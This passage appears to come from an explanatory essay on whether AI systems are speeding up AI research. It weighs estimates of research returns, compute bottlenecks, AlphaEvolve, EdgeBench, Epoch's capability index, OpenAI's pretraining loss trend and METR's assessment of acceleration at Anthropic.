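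Forethought, the research organization where Davidson works, concluded in 2025 that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In a later model, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6 at the moment of full automation, with a central value of 1.2. This range includes both a rapid acceleration and a steady slowdown. They adjusted the historical estimates upward because better models are both more capable and cheaper to run, and downward because experiments may stay scarce.

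The answer depends on what counts as effort. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, r is log 3/log 2, or about 1.6. If effort also includes computing power for experiments, and by that measure quadruples each year, r falls to about 0.8.

Estimates of r depend just as much on what counts as output. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each combination of the public training methods and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. An estimate of r that counted only the gain from models and training methods would be about a third as large as one that counted both gains. Some of the data gain should count, because filtering text well also takes research, but part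 of it came simply from collecting more of the web. The largest training run was tiny by current standards, so the split may differ in leading models.

Estimates from short data series can also be misleading. The human effort needed for a 1% gain on the NanoGPT speedrun has stayed flat, which would put β near zero and r far above 1, but the data cover only one halving of the training time.

### Whether experiments hold research back

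An AI system that thinks faster still has to wait for chips to run its experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labor can replace computing power. If both have equal weight, total research effort is

R = [½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where L is labor and E is computing power for experiments, each relative to today. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(L·E).) The table shows what happens to total effort when AI multiplies labor while computing power stays the same.

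| σ | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

If σ is below 1, even unlimited labor can multiply research effort only up to a fixed limit, and self-improvement eventually stalls no matter how high r was at the start.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what leading AI laboratories spent on research computing and staff. In their baseline, labor and computing power are strong substitutes. In an alternative version, which assumes that experiments at the scale of the best models need more and more computing power, σ is close to zero. If each of these experiments needs ten times as many chips, a laboratory with ten times as many chips can run no more of them than before. The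 data alone aren't enough to tell which estimate is right, because that depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

One reply to the objection is that more efficient software also lets experiments run on fewer chips. If training a model of a given ability takes half as many chips, the laboratory can run twice as many such experiments. This helps answer questions about models of that ability, but not questions that arise only at the full size of the newest models. Another reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. METR thought its agents spent their experiment money wastefully on the speedrun, so better agents could probably improve on this, but only until the waste is gone.

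Experiments also compete with other uses of the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between computing power for running experiments, for running AI researchers, and for training the next model. If any of the three is in short supply, better models may do less to improve algorithms. A laboratory that moves chips from experiments to AI researchers therefore eases one shortage but worsens another.

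### AlphaEvolve's savings in training

Google DeepMind has measured a small closed loop in which an AI system sped up the training of its own underlying models. The system, AlphaEvolve, was announced in May 2025. It has Gemini models propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically, and builds on the best versions. One target was a matrix-multiplication routine that Google uses to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve made the routine 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

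The cause of the gain is unusually clear, because Google replaced one component and measured the difference. Extra chips or staff do not explain it, although engineers chose the problem and wrote the test. But the gain was small. The routine became 23% faster, which cut its running time by 19%, but this saved only 1% of training time, so the routine must have accounted for only about 5% of training. On the trend that Karpathy calculated for GPT-2, where the cost falls each year to 40% of the previous year's, a saving of 1% equals about four days of progress.

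The effect on the next round is smaller still. If Google put the whole saving into research, research effort would rise by 1%, and at λ = 0.75 progress would become 0.75% faster. Progress would accelerate only if such improvements kept coming and each new model found larger ones or found them sooner.

### Learning speed between generations

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* tests whether newer models improve their work faster. For this comparison, it uses 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.9 points on average. It measures learning speed as the number of points gained over a two-hour run.

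This gain increased about eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That is three doublings, or one every 74 days (about two and a half months). ByteDance Seed's fitted trend, which uses the two best models at each release date, gives a doubling time of about three months. Over a year, learning speed would increase 30-fold at the faster rate and 16-fold at the slower one.

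Newer GPT models submitted more work, but newer models in other families did not. Later models generally turned a larger share of their submissions into new best scores. Prior knowledge could explain part of this increase, because two models can make equally poor first attempts even though one knows much more about how to fix them.

The trend also cannot continue for long on this scale. If the best model gained 25 points in two hours, two more doublings would take it past the maximum score of 100.

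We can infer little about r from this result. If r were above 1, the doubling time would shrink, and a straight line fitted to 221 days of data cannot show that. The test also doesn't show why the newer models learn faster. Their developers used more chips, more people and new training methods as well as help from earlier models, and *EdgeBench* measures only the finished models.

### Epoch AI's capability trend

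The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers a longer period, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5 about 162. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of the models that reason at length, and by 14 points a year after that.

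The pace of progress therefore more than doubled at a time when agents could do little research. People developed the new method and laboratories then spent heavily on applying it, so a jump in the rate of progress is not in itself evidence that AI is improving AI.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to early data on four measures of AI capability and checked their forecasts against later results. One curve was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date, as the equation above does when r exceeds 1. On three of the measures, the best forecasts overall came from two straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, although several accelerating curves did almost as well. The fourth measure, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that showed acceleration mostly cover programming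 and mathematics, where software can check answers and laboratories can train models directly on the results.

Data up to September 2026 show no further break. Extending the reasoning-era line to the end of August gives a score of 165, with a 90% interval from about 162 to 171. The record was still 162.5, near the bottom of that interval. But the index has no natural unit. If each further point takes more research than the last, a straight line already implies rising productivity or rising effort.

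### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, shows a larger break. It records how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, as measured by their log-perplexity on code from OpenAI's own codebase that they had not trained on. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text.

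*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, leaving out an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and by 17% a year after it. At these rates, log-perplexity fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before.

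There are several doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token is not comparable between tokenizers without a correction, though a change in 2024 cannot explain a break in 2026. The held-out sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact.

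If the break is real, the main alternative to AI-driven research as an explanation is a backlog of human research. The blogger gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, when OpenAI fixed the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, and the company could also use computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. The record fits this account well. As Mowshowitz points out, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and the steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

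Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would help separate these explanations. If multiplying training compute by ten lowers log-perplexity by 0.1, compute alone would have to grow 36-fold a year to produce the new rate. A laboratory that had fallen behind could manage that once, but not for several years, so a backlog should run out. If log-perplexity kept falling fast through 2027, that would be much better evidence of a change in how research works. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as that year.

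Loss and capability can also move separately. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its results. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse happened in the 2026 break, when loss fell much faster but the ECI stayed on its trend line. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model with better pretraining may therefore gain less on tests that reward long reasoning.

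### An outside look at one laboratory

None of these public records separates AI's research contribution from the contributions of people and computing power. METR tried to do so with internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use.

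METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the increase at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

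Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers a different reading based on public data. OpenAI's models had a single, roughly twofold speedup in 2024, and Anthropic's had one in late 2025. The pace was fairly steady before and after each. Nobody credits AI researchers with the speedup at OpenAI, so Anthropic's may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later. METR's remark about late 2025 partly agrees with this. The two readings differ most on what should happen next, because a new training method gives a one-time increase in pace, whereas a growing contribution from AI should keep increasing it.

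If AI did cause most of the doubling, it must have multiplied research labor by far more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

1. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If only software sped up, it had to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
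2. Finding software improvements takes labor and experiments. If the two are equally important, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff estimate that AI makes them about 12 times faster. This is consistent with Cotra's figure, but people's impressions of how much AI helps them are weak evidence.

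Cotra's second step sets σ to 1, which assumes an answer to the dispute about experiments. Under the formula for total effort, a σ of 0.5 limits effort to twice its present level, too little for software to improve three times as fast, as in the Anthropic result. That result is therefore evidence against the strictest bottleneck, if AI was the cause and experiments did not become much more plentiful. A threefold rise in effort takes about 14 times as much labor at σ = 0.8 and nine times at σ = 1. An estimate of 10 or 12 times as much labor is too rough to distinguish these two values, although at 1,000 times as much labor they imply levels of total effort that differ by a factor of almost four. Davidson reaches a similar view. The Anthropic result weakens the claim that extra labor barely helps, but it does not test whether scarce computing power will cap the speedup at several times today's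 pace.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson notes that this finding covers only the next 12 months, that METR is not confident of it, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Progress accelerates only if each step raises research effort by more than it raises the effort needed for the next step, so one large speedup is not enough. Suppose that total effort, counting both labor and computing power, used to double every year while progress stayed steady. Two years of progress then quadrupled the effort needed to keep the same pace. If those two years of progress also multiplied research labor by ten, and the number of chips stayed fixed, total effort would rise by a factor of 3.2 at σ = 1. That is less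 than four, so progress would slow unless the laboratory kept adding chips or people. If effort had grown by only 50% a year, the effort needed would have risen by a factor of 2.25, and research would accelerate without new chips. Published data on laboratories' staff and experiments are too sparse to say which case is closer to the truth.
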